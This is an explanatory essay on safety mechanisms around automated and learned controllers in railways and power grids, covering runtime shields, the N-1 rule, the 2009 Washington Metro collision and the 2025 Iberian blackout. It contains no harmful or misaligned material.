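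This design is attractive for AI because the simple controller doesn't have to do the complex controller's job. An emergency brake, for example, can't keep trains to a timetable and doesn't need to. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the design as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but the runtime check determines whether they reach the physical equipment. The rule for switching between the controllers is difficult to get right. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that quick checks are only as good as the safety calculations behind them, and become overcautious when those calculations are restrictive. AŽD's engineers had found the same problem in the braking curves.

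Railways also have an unusually good simple controller, because stopping a train nearly always makes it safer. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the ground-collision avoidance system described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre as its safe action. Stopping a power grid or a water supply would cause the harm that the limits exist to prevent, so a shield around a learned grid controller needs a different safe action.

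### AI in dispatching and driving

Most research on AI for running trains concerns the optimiser. When a breakdown upsets the timetable, someone has to decide quickly which trains to hold, reroute or cancel. Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* that these decisions still depend mostly on human expertise, and that reinforcement learning often does worse than conventional optimisation methods and struggles on dense networks. They propose training separate policies for dispatching and routing, because dispatching decisions are rare and a single policy sees far more examples of routing.

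Learned methods are attractive mainly because they are fast. *Review on Electric Railway System Optimization* (2026) rates several of them as fast enough for real-time rescheduling, while some conventional timetabling methods are too slow. One learned method in the review chooses a train's speed along the route to balance punctuality against energy use. If it chose badly under ETCS, the train might arrive late or waste electricity, but it would still have to stop within its movement authority.

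### What the standards say about AI inside the protection layer

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railway applications, gives the tolerable rate of dangerous failures at SIL 4 as between one in a billion and one in a hundred million per hour for each function. A railway could not demonstrate such a low rate by trial running alone. It would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years for a single unit, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a hundred million per hour. The standards therefore depend heavily on how engineers specify, build and check the software.

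Learned software fits badly into that process. The European standard for railway software, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), lists AI and machine learning as "not recommended" at all four levels. This is not quite a ban, since a developer may still use them after documenting the reasons. CENELEC, the European body for electrical standards, sees four unsolved problems:

- The training data must be complete enough that an unrepresented situation is very unlikely to occur.
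- Engineers cannot inspect the structure of the trained software, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered.
- The software approximates its function statistically, which makes it hard to confirm that it has learned the right one.
- Small changes to an input, such as a few details in a picture, can completely change the output.

The general industrial standard, IEC 61508, is slightly more permissive. It advises against AI from SIL 2 upwards, according to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022).

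CENELEC recommends monitoring complicated software with a "safety bag", an independent computer, built to a different specification, that makes sure the main computer takes "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". CENELEC's standard doesn't mention AI in this connection, but ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), an international technical report, covers conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, AI inside a safety function, and AI as a tool for designing one. A successor to the report will set requirements for all three uses, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, but parts of the successor were still in draft in 2026.

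The railway standard is unlikely to loosen soon. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) describes a draft amendment that will clarify the provisions on AI without changing the requirements, because AI standards for safety-critical uses are still at an early stage. For example, the amendment will clarify that the advice against AI does not strictly apply to support tools. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) gives April 2027 as the amendment's publication date.

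Pressure to put AI inside the protection layer comes mainly from driverless trains. ETCS enforces speeds and distances but doesn't detect a fallen tree or a car on a level crossing, so the driver still has to watch for them. On an open line without a driver, a camera system would have to do this, using machine learning to recognise objects. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that railways do not currently use AI for this task because an error could kill people. CLEARSY (2026), a French rail safety company, suggests a compromise in which the learned program must produce results that a conventional safety controller can verify against the same inputs. This may work for some tasks, but verifying that a track is empty is harder than confirming an obstacle the program has reported.

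### The 2009 Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary one near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. Neither the protection system nor the ATO used AI, and the core design dated from the 1970s. The two were properly separate. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) explains that the ATO drove at the lowest of three speeds: the limit from the protection system, a speed set for the timetable, and a speed for stopping at the next platform. It could therefore never go faster than the protection system allowed, and controllers at headquarters couldn't raise that limit.

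The fault was in the equipment that detected trains. A track circuit sends an electrical signal through a section of rail, and a train's wheels divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The section counts as empty if the signal arrives and occupied if it doesn't, so a broken wire or a power cut would stop trains rather than let them collide. But the design had no defence against a false signal that looked like the real one.

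Five days before the collision, technicians had replaced a component of one track circuit and increased its transmitter power. At the higher power, an unwanted oscillation leaked through the equipment racks into the receiver and imitated the proper signal. From then on, the circuit missed almost every train. An undetected train lost its speed commands, which the system treated as an order to stop, but its momentum could carry it into the next section, where it was detected again.

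On 22 June one train entered the section slowly because of congestion and stopped with its whole length inside it. The train behind had also stopped. After 39 seconds the protection system, which detected no train ahead, gave the second train a limit of 55 mph (89 km/h), and the ATO accelerated. A curve and a fence hid the stationary train from the operator. She applied the emergency brake when she saw it, but she didn't have enough distance to stop.

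Separating the ATO from the protection system could not prevent the collision, because the limit the ATO followed was based on false information. The fail-safe rule contributed to the collision by stopping the first train where the system couldn't detect it. Stopping keeps a train from hitting anything ahead of it, but the system must still detect the stopped train to protect it from the one behind.

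A train that disappears from one section without appearing in the next is an obvious sign of a fault, but the protection system checked only the current state of each circuit. The control centre's computers did generate alarms for missing trains, about 3,000 a week across the network, along with 5,000 for empty sections that appeared occupied. These alarms cleared themselves. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, concluded that controllers could not have been expected to notice the danger.

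Two near-collisions in 2005 had a similar cause. The transit authority afterwards developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed knew of it. A 1980 study of how collisions might happen had not examined track circuit failures.

The NTSB recommended checking track data in real time for trains that had disappeared from it. It also named two possible forms of redundancy, a backup track circuit system and a separate train-tracking system, which would give the protection system a second source of information about where the trains are. After the accident the Metro switched to manual driving, but the protection system still set the maximum speed using the same track circuits.

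### Wrong data and poor but permitted decisions

ETCS also depends on its inputs. Its on-board equipment has a target of no more than one dangerous failure in a billion hours, but ERA explains that this covers only failures to command the brakes when the information received requires it. If someone enters too high a braking figure for a freight train, the equipment can work perfectly and still intervene too late. A utility that installed a protection layer around an AI would likewise need to check whether its pressure gauges or voltage sensors were reliable, especially if the AI and the protection layer shared them.

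The protection system also lets the optimiser make any safe decision, however bad it is in other ways. Suppose a dispatching program minimises the total delay of all trains, counting each train equally. At a busy junction it might hold a crowded commuter train for twenty minutes to save two nearly empty trains eleven minutes each. It might also delay the same rural service every evening, because that service has few connections to disrupt. The interlocking would accept both decisions because no routes conflict, and ETCS would only make sure that the waiting trains stopped in the right place. Counting passengers instead of trains would correct the first decision but could make the second more likely. To protect the rural service, the railway would have to add a limit on that service's delays to the dispatching program.

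## Power transmission: security margins and a learning controller

Unlike a railway, which can stop a train when something goes wrong, a power grid has to keep supplying its customers when a line breaks, so its operators keep some capacity free. The transmission grid consists of the high-voltage lines that carry electricity from power stations to towns, and the company that runs it is called a transmission system operator. Operators try to meet demand at the lowest cost within a set of limits, many of which apply to the load on each line.

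### Thermal limits and the N-1 rule

Current heats a power line, making it expand and sag towards the trees and roads below. Too much heat also permanently weakens the metal. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, the largest current it may carry continuously. A line's loading ratio, ρ, is its actual current divided by this limit. Heating rises with the square of the current, so a line at ρ = 1.2 produces 44% more heat than at its limit.

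A transmission line takes minutes to heat up, so it can survive a brief overload. If the overload lasts, automatic equipment disconnects the line, and its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. Engineers call this chain of failures a cascade. Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008) note in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* that overloaded lines cascaded in the North American blackout of 2003 and the European one of 2006.

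The N-1 rule is meant to keep a single fault from starting a cascade. ENTSO-E (2023), the association of European transmission operators, defines it as requiring that the system can always withstand the unexpected loss of one component without breaking its security limits. N is the number of components in service.

Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect a power station to a city. If they were carrying 200 MW between them and one failed, the other would have to carry all 200 MW, twice its limit, and would soon disconnect as well. The N-1 rule therefore limits the pair to 100 MW in total, or 50 MW each. The proportion of unused capacity falls as lines are added. Three such lines may carry 200 MW of their 300 MW, and ten may carry 900 MW of their 1,000 MW.

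In a real network, power spreads over many routes, so operators have to simulate each failure. They require that

|fₗₖ| ≤ Fₗ for every line l and every single failure k

where fₗₖ is the flow on line l after failure k, and Fₗ is that line's limit. A grid with 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible line failures, and each leaves 999 lines to check, which makes almost a million conditions. The rule is a hard constraint, but an unusual one, because it applies to failures that have not happened.

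Operators have some freedom in how they apply it. In real time, they may count on corrective action after the fault, as Wehenkel, Hofmann and colleagues (2017) explain in *The GARPUR Project*. If each line in the example could carry 120 MW for fifteen minutes, and a power station in the city could add 20 MW within that time, the two lines together could safely carry 120 MW.

The rule can be expensive. Suppose the city needs 150 MW. The distant station could supply all of it for €40 per megawatt-hour, while the station in the city charges €90. The rule limits imports over the lines to 100 MW, so the other 50 MW must come from the local station, which adds €2,500 an hour. An optimiser that checked only the present load on each line would buy all 150 MW from the distant station, because each line would carry 75 MW, well within its limit.

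No grid could survive every combination of failures. The power engineer Florin Capitanescu points out that trying to build one that could would be prohibitively expensive, even if it were physically possible, and that in practice the N-1 rule sets the balance between cost and security.

### Grid2Op and the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

An operator can relieve an overloaded line by paying a cheap power station to produce less and an expensive one to produce more. It can also redirect the flows by changing which lines connect to each other inside a substation. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) describes this switching as cheaper, but the number of possible arrangements is enormous. A substation with two metal bars and six lines that can each connect to either bar has 32 distinct arrangements, and ten such substations together have about a million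 billion.

Researchers hope a learned controller can find good arrangements quickly. To test this, the French grid operator RTE and its partners launched a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), the organisers' review of the 2020 round, compares their aim to that of ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that sped up research on image recognition.

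Contestants train and test their controllers in Grid2Op, a simulator that calculates the flows on every line after each action. It disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long, and a run ends early if the grid collapses. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes the first round, in which controllers had to operate a grid for several days in five-minute steps. The organisers scored them on ten secret scenarios. That grid had 20 lines, and *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the one used in 2020 had 59.

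The 2020 competition had one track with unplanned outages and another with unfamiliar patterns of generation and demand. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) reports that four of the top five entries on both tracks combined machine learning with simulation. The top five also included a controller that used no machine learning and simulated sets of switching actions that its designers had computed beforehand. Much of the winners' success may therefore have come from checking actions in a simulator before taking them.

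### A shield, step by step

A shield makes that check compulsory. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, a preprint from April 2026, puts one around a controller trained in Grid2Op. At each time step, the system goes through four stages:

1. **Propose.** The learned controller reads the line loadings, the output of the generators, the demand and the layout of the grid. It then proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line to push power onto other routes.
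2. **Simulate.** The shield calculates what the loading of every line would be one step later if the action took effect.
3. **Veto.** It rejects the action if the highest predicted loading is above a threshold, which Malik sets at 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix.
4. **Replace.** It substitutes another action. In the main text, the shield searches a small set of prepared actions for a safe one that changes as little as possible in the original proposal. In the appendix, it simply does nothing for that step.

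The choice of replacement action matters because doing nothing is safe only when the grid is already safe. Suppose a storm has brought down a line and pushed line A to 104% of its limit. The controller proposes to disconnect line B, but the shield predicts that this would reduce A to 97% and push line C to 103%, so it vetoes the action. If the shield's replacement is to do nothing, A stays at 104%, which also breaks the limit.

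A search for a better replacement might find that disconnecting line D would leave A at 98% and C at 96%. The shield would allow this, but it checks only one step ahead. If demand rose by 3% in the following step, A would be at 101%, and the controller might have no action left to relieve it. The same problem arises with a train that has broken no rule but can no longer stop in time.

### The outage test of April 2026

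Malik tested the shield on a small grid by forcing a line out of service. The results are averages over 20 runs of at most 200 steps each. In the "layered" controller, a learned upper level proposes changes to the grid's layout and a lower level carries them out safely. Malik also moved controllers trained on the small grid to a larger one without retraining them. The table gives both sets of results.

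| Grid | Controller | Steps survived (of 200) | Peak loading (limit = 1) | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with outage | Unshielded | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small, with outage | Shielded | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small, with outage | Layered and shielded | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large | Unshielded | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large | Layered, unshielded | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
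| Large | Layered and shielded | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

On the small grid, the shielded controller lasted about three times as long as the unshielded one, but its average peak loading was still 14% above the limit, which means about 30% more heat in the line than at the limit. Malik describes safety under the shield as "a runtime invariant", a condition that always holds, but it did not hold in this test. Some of the excess may have come from the outage itself, before any controller could respond, and some from looking only one step ahead, but Malik does not separate the two.

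The layered controller did much better, but the shield may account for little of the difference. It intervened only once every four runs on average, and Malik did not test the layered controller without it on the small grid. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A controller that failed in 14% of such runs would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 without a failure.

The results on the large grid are even weaker evidence. Every version survived all 200 steps, so the test provides no evidence that a shield was necessary, and the version with only a shield had a higher peak loading than the unprotected one. Malik nevertheless writes that unlayered controllers broke limits or failed early on the large grid as well. The test was also short, since 200 steps would cover less than 17 hours at the competition's pace of five minutes a step.

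The preprint has one author and reads like a draft, with an instruction to replace two of the figures still in the text. It gives the large grid 59 lines in one passage and 118 connection points in another, but joining that many points into one network takes at least 117 lines. In the appendix, the lower level of the layered controller is just the shield, so it is hard to tell how the layered controller differs from the shielded one.

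A more basic problem is that the shield does not enforce the N-1 rule. It checks whether an action would overload any line in the grid as it stands, but not whether the grid could then survive the loss of another line. It would let a controller load the two 100 MW lines to 95 MW each. According to the appendix, the controller could only do nothing or disconnect a line, so every change it made removed a possible route for the power. To enforce the rule on a 59-line grid, the shield would need up to 59 more simulations for each action it considered, which is feasible for a few actions but slow for thousands.

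Better evidence suggests that learned controllers need help of this kind. Zetto and colleagues tested a method modelled on AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. The method searches through sequences of future actions instead of checking a single step. The researchers concluded in August 2026 that a reliable controller needed some rules drawn from knowledge of power grids in addition to reinforcement learning. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) accepts that learned controllers do well in these simulations, but says that human operators must be able to audit their recommendations before anyone relies on them in a real grid.

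GridOptions, TenneT's advisory tool, is a more cautious design than any of these controllers because operators make the decisions. They can consider information that no simulation includes, such as a repair crew's report.

### The case against a fixed N-1 rule

These controllers operate within fixed limits, but many researchers think the N-1 rule itself needs to change. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF says the rule's main weakness is that it leaves out how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. A line across a sheltered valley counts the same as one on a stormy ridge, and a failure that would black out a village counts the same as one that would black out a capital.

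Suppose the operator in the city example ignored the rule and brought in all 150 MW over the two lines. If one line failed, the other would soon disconnect too. A two-hour blackout would cost €3 million if each megawatt-hour of lost supply cost residents and businesses €10,000. Two lines that each fail once a year have about a 1 in 4,380 chance of a failure in any given hour, so the expected loss is about €685 an hour. Following the rule costs €2,500 an hour, which is more than the expected loss it avoids. In a storm that made failures 20 times as likely, the expected loss would rise to €13,700 an hour, far more than the cost of following the rule. The storm might also bring down both lines at once, which the rule does not cover.

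GARPUR, a European research project with seven transmission operators, spent four years developing an alternative. The *Final Report Summary* sets out a method with four parts. Its objective is to minimise the total cost to society, including the cost of interruptions to customers. The project recognised that this objective alone could leave small, vulnerable areas with more interruptions, so it added a chance constraint: a reliability target, for example a 99.9% probability that no severe interruption occurs. If the target applied separately to each hour, it would allow severe interruptions in about nine hours a year.

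The other two parts make the calculation manageable. Operators may ignore failures whose combined risk is below a threshold, so they would prepare for fewer failures in calm weather and more in a storm. If no available action meets the target, they raise the threshold step by step until one does. This always produces an answer, but it means ignoring more risks when the grid is under the most strain. Operators would need to see on screen how far the threshold had risen.

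GARPUR tested parts of the method with grid operators:

- RTE simulated four strategies on a corridor in south-eastern France. The probabilistic approach gave a similar level of reliability to today's at a lower operating cost.
- Statnett, the Norwegian operator, compared plans for expanding its grid. The more secure plan cost far more than it would have saved in interruptions, and choosing the cheaper one saved about 25%, or €130 million.
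- Landsnet, the Icelandic operator, calculated risks in its control room from snapshots of the live grid taken every few minutes. The results matched its operators' experience and added to what the N-1 check told them.

These findings are promising, but they come from the project that designed the method. The French comparison was a simulation on prototype software, and in the Icelandic trial the method informed people's decisions but did not control the grid.

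### Why operators keep the rule

In *Framework for Evaluating and Comparing Performance of Power System Reliability Criteria*, Deconinck and Van Hertem agree that the N-1 rule is increasingly inadequate, but report that operators are reluctant to give up a criterion that is easy and transparent. An engineer can remove a line from the model, recalculate the flows and show a regulator whether the grid passes. A probabilistic method needs failure rates for every component, weather forecasts and a price for each hour without electricity. GARPUR's *Current practices, drivers and barriers for new reliability standards* lists the obstacles: the methods are laborious, reliable data are scarce, and the results are hard to understand and to justify to the public.

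Poor data would be a particular problem for an optimiser. In the city example, ignoring the rule on a calm day looks cheaper if each line fails once a year. If each line actually failed four times a year, the expected loss would be about €2,740 an hour and the rule would be worth its cost. The program would also tend to favour lines whose estimated failure rates were too low, as any optimiser with an inexact model would. The N-1 rule doesn't use failure rates, so errors in them cannot weaken it.

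Probabilistic assessment and the N-1 principle can also work together. ENTSO-E (2025) describes the first as a complement to the second, and operators in the European Union must develop a common method for it. REGlobal's *Probabilistic risk assessment for European transmission system operators* gives 2027 as the deadline. North America's planning standard requires the grid to perform better after more likely failures. PSERC, an American research centre for power engineering, therefore calls the standard "philosophically risk-based", although the grid either passes or fails each test. An AI controller could follow the same pattern, with the N-1 rule as a hard constraint and a risk estimate that tightens the limits further in a storm. This would give up the savings from relaxing the rule on calm days, but a mistaken failure rate could do much less damage.

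### When preventing small failures makes large ones more likely

Both approaches usually assess the grid as it is today. But over the years demand grows and engineers strengthen the lines that have caused trouble, so today's limits affect how much margin the grid will have later. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) studies this with a simulation called OPA.

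In each round of the simulation, which can stand for a day, demand rises very slightly and a few lines may fail at random. Lines that overload as a result may fail too. If customers lose power, the program raises the limits of the lines that failed. Growing demand uses up the grid's margin and the upgrades restore it, until the two roughly balance. In one run, the average loading settled at about 70%.

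Dobson and colleagues then simulated operators who deal with small problems more effectively. In the model, overloaded lines were prevented from failing whenever there were fewer than ten of them. Small cascades became rarer, but once the grid had settled into a new balance, large cascades were more frequent than before. Small blackouts had been prompting upgrades, and without them the grid could run with less margin for a large disturbance. They compare this to forest fires, where putting out every small fire lets undergrowth build up and feed a huge fire later.

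Ren and colleagues used the same model to study the N-1 rule. In one version, the program strengthened lines whenever the grid could not survive one of its ten most severe line failures. In the other, it strengthened lines only after they had failed in a blackout. The N-1 version had fewer small cascades but otherwise almost the same distribution of blackout sizes. It also needed about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt delivered, and its average line loading was about 41% lower.

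That would be a poor return on a very large investment, but the model is too simple to be conclusive. It leaves out voltage problems, faulty protection equipment and human error. It also meets the N-1 rule by enlarging lines, whereas a control room often has to meet it by reducing the flows on existing lines.

Real data give the model some support. Carreras, Newman and Dobson found in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (2016) that large blackouts in western North America pose a greater total risk than medium-sized ones, although they are rarer. In *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues have since tested OPA on a detailed model of the western grid.

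Other researchers explain the frequency of large blackouts differently. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, argue that it reflects the sizes of cities. In their model, the probability that a blackout affects more than x customers is roughly

P(S > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

for large x. The exponent α comes from the distribution of city sizes, and the state of the grid affects only C. With α = 1.37, the value in some of their simulations, blackouts above a given size are about 23 times as common as those above ten times that size. If the same parts of the grid broke away each time, reducing the permitted loading of the lines from 90% to 70% of their emergency limits would make large blackouts only about 29% rarer. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest that local generation and storage, which help people get through a blackout, may be a better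 investment than stronger lines.

The results of all these models depend on their assumptions. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) shows that changing the rules for how overloaded lines fail can change the whole distribution of blackout sizes. Under some rules, nearly every blackout is either very small or very large. Dobson and colleagues leave open how close real grids are to the balance their simulation reaches.

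Even so, the experiment with small cascades is a useful warning about learned controllers, because they clear small overloads. Dobson and colleagues propose an additional operating limit on how readily failures spread. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, one initial fault leads to two failures in total. At 0.9 it leads to ten, and above 1 the cascade can keep growing until it has spread across the whole grid. Such a limit would complement the N-1 rule, which guards against the first failure, although it is still difficult to measure the spread reliably in a working grid.

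Grid planners could also use the controller's records. Dobson and colleagues note that engineers already respond to near misses, though less strongly than to blackouts. If a controller relieved the same line forty times in a summer, its operator could treat that as a reason to strengthen the line, even though no customer had lost power.

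## Power cuts in which protective limits spread the failure

Power stations, solar panels and data centres, like overloaded power lines, disconnect from the grid automatically to avoid damage, often when the voltage passes a set limit. Each limit makes sense for the equipment it protects. But if one disconnection pushes the voltage closer to the next device's limit, the limits together can cause a much larger failure than any of them prevents.

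Protective limits spread failures in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, and on a smaller scale in Virginia in 2024 and 2026. No AI controller caused any of these events, but they are evidence about how to design automatic limits, including the ones engineers put around an AI.

### How the voltage rose in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators spent most of a year investigating. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

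Operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of its equipment. Equipment lowers the voltage around it when it absorbs reactive power and raises the voltage when it supplies reactive power. A lightly loaded high-voltage line supplies reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when less electricity flows.

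Shortly after noon, power flows and voltages on the grid began to swing, first for five minutes and then for another three. Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting lines inside Spain. Those steps reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 the voltage on Spain's 400 kV network was still below 420 kV, within the normal European range. The table shows what followed.

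| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW. Small wind and solar units totalling 208 MW reduce output or disconnect. Net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
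| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spanish and Portuguese generators begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each plant that disconnected because of the high voltage stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further for the plants that remained. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers to save the rest of the grid, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It responds to falling frequency, a sign of too little generation, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage because less power flows through the lines.

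Digital Substation, a trade publication, notes that the operators' calculations had shown the grid was N-1 secure all morning. The N-1 rule covers one unexpected loss, but here each loss helped cause the next.

### Limits that were too close together

Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV for short periods. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The margin between the highest voltage the grid operator could accept and the voltage at which a plant could legally disconnect was therefore zero for some plants and 5 kV for the rest. With the usual European ceiling of 420 kV, it would have been 15 or 20 kV.

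The panel found that some plants had even tighter settings, which would disconnect them at voltages below the legal threshold. Others disconnected with no delay to let a brief spike pass, or measured the voltage at some distance from their connection to the grid. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, but the panel could not establish the cause of most of them. The evidence for the overall pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence about any particular plant.

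One limit set too low can cause several generators to disconnect. Suppose, as an invented example, that five solar farms share a network at 432 kV, and each farm that disconnects raises the voltage by 2 kV. Farm A disconnects at 435 kV, farm B at 437 kV and the other three at 439 kV. A disturbance adds 3 kV, so A disconnects and the voltage rises to 437 kV. B then disconnects, the voltage rises to 439 kV, and the other three disconnect. If A's limit had also been 437 kV, all five farms would have stayed connected.

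### The missing voltage control

The disconnections would have mattered less if other equipment had brought the voltage down. Most Spanish renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they produced. A solar farm that absorbed 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW would absorb only 10 at 50 MW, however high the voltage was. EPRI (2025), an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used that capability. The grid operator planned to start using it in late 2025.

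Conventional power stations had to help control the voltage by matching a reference value for reactive power at least 75% of the time, and several large generators fell short. The rules did not specify how power stations should respond to rapid changes, and there was no financial penalty for missing the target.

The grid also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators switched them by hand and had disconnected some minutes earlier, when the swings briefly made the voltage too low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators did not have time to connect the rest. The panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the stabilising effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

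The panel did not assign liability. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had already recommended a review of overvoltage settings to prevent incorrect disconnections. It had an interest in drawing attention to other companies' equipment, but the panel later found the same problem. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, places more weight on institutions, because regulation had kept renewable plants from using voltage control they were certified to provide. Spain has since changed that rule, and the change took full effect on 17 March 2026, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

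The panel's recommendations, which are voluntary, also include automatic switching for the reactors, a 420 kV upper voltage limit in Spain, and checks of protection settings after any unexpected disconnection, even on an ordinary day.

### Data centres that left the grid in Virginia

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a 230 kV line there and caused a short circuit. This led data centres to withdraw about 1,500 MW of demand, according to the *Incident Review* from NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid.

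After a short circuit, automatic equipment disconnects the line and then reconnects it to check whether the fault has gone, for example because a fallen branch has dropped clear. This line's equipment was set to try three times from each end. The fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another drop in voltage, and there were six drops in 82 seconds. The grid's protection cleared each one correctly in less than 0.07 seconds.

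Data centres have batteries that take over instantly when the voltage drops, and most battery systems return the load to the grid once the voltage recovers. But at many of the sites, three drops within a minute would typically trigger a switch to backup power that lasted until somebody reversed it by hand. NERC (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. The first three drops lasted 0.17 seconds in total, and the third came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and stayed off for hours.

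Both automatic systems worked as their owners had set them to. The line's equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect it because many faults are temporary, and the data centres were set to disconnect after repeated voltage drops. The effect on the grid was mild. Voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators corrected it by disconnecting equipment that supplied reactive power.

A much larger disconnection followed on the morning of 22 July 2026. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that day that more than 3 GW of demand had disconnected. PJM, which operates the grid from Washington to Chicago, later estimated the loss at about 3.8 GW, nearly 4% of its demand at the time. A 230 kV line had failed mechanically, and the protection had again cleared the fault correctly.

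This time the data centres disconnected in two waves. In the first, 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid. Another 1,099 MW then disconnected in response to the higher voltage. (These preliminary figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total.) As in Spain, rising voltage caused more equipment to disconnect. Unlike in Spain, where the loss of generation lowered the frequency, the loss of demand in Virginia raised it.

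PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, well under the 30 that the standards allow. It told McLaughlin that the event had not affected reliability, but by November it was describing such events as serious threats. PJM was asking for new rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress the danger. The growth in these events from 1,500 MW to 3,800 MW in two years still supports its case, because the grid has to absorb the whole change at once.

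### The standards that followed

In 2024, NERC's mandatory standards did not apply to data centres. PJM had faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose electronics also disconnected during minor disturbances, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for them.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) moved towards binding rules shortly before the second event. In June 2026 it told PJM it was concerned that customers with large loads had no ride-through requirements, which would oblige them to stay connected during a disturbance, according to PJM (2026). On 16 July, six days before the data centres disconnected, FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file its first standards for "computational loads", such as data centres. By the same date, NERC must also propose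 criteria for registering the operators of these loads, and it must submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. FERC wanted more certainty than NERC's voluntary timetable offered.

Walton (2026) reported in October, in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, that NERC's draft covered computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November. PJM had said in August that NERC's first phase would not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expected in 2027.

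PJM's own proposal would fill that gap sooner. In its filing of 16 November, PJM (2026) asked for voltage and frequency ride-through rules to take effect on 16 January 2027 for computational loads of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to comply before connecting, and existing ones would have at least a year to do so. PJM serves about 10 GW of these loads and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030.

A per-site threshold does not limit the combined effect of smaller sites. A hundred 40 MW data centres could withdraw 4 GW without the rule applying to any of them. In Spain, rooftop solar systems far below 1 MW contributed noticeably to the cascade, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

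### When switching off is unsafe

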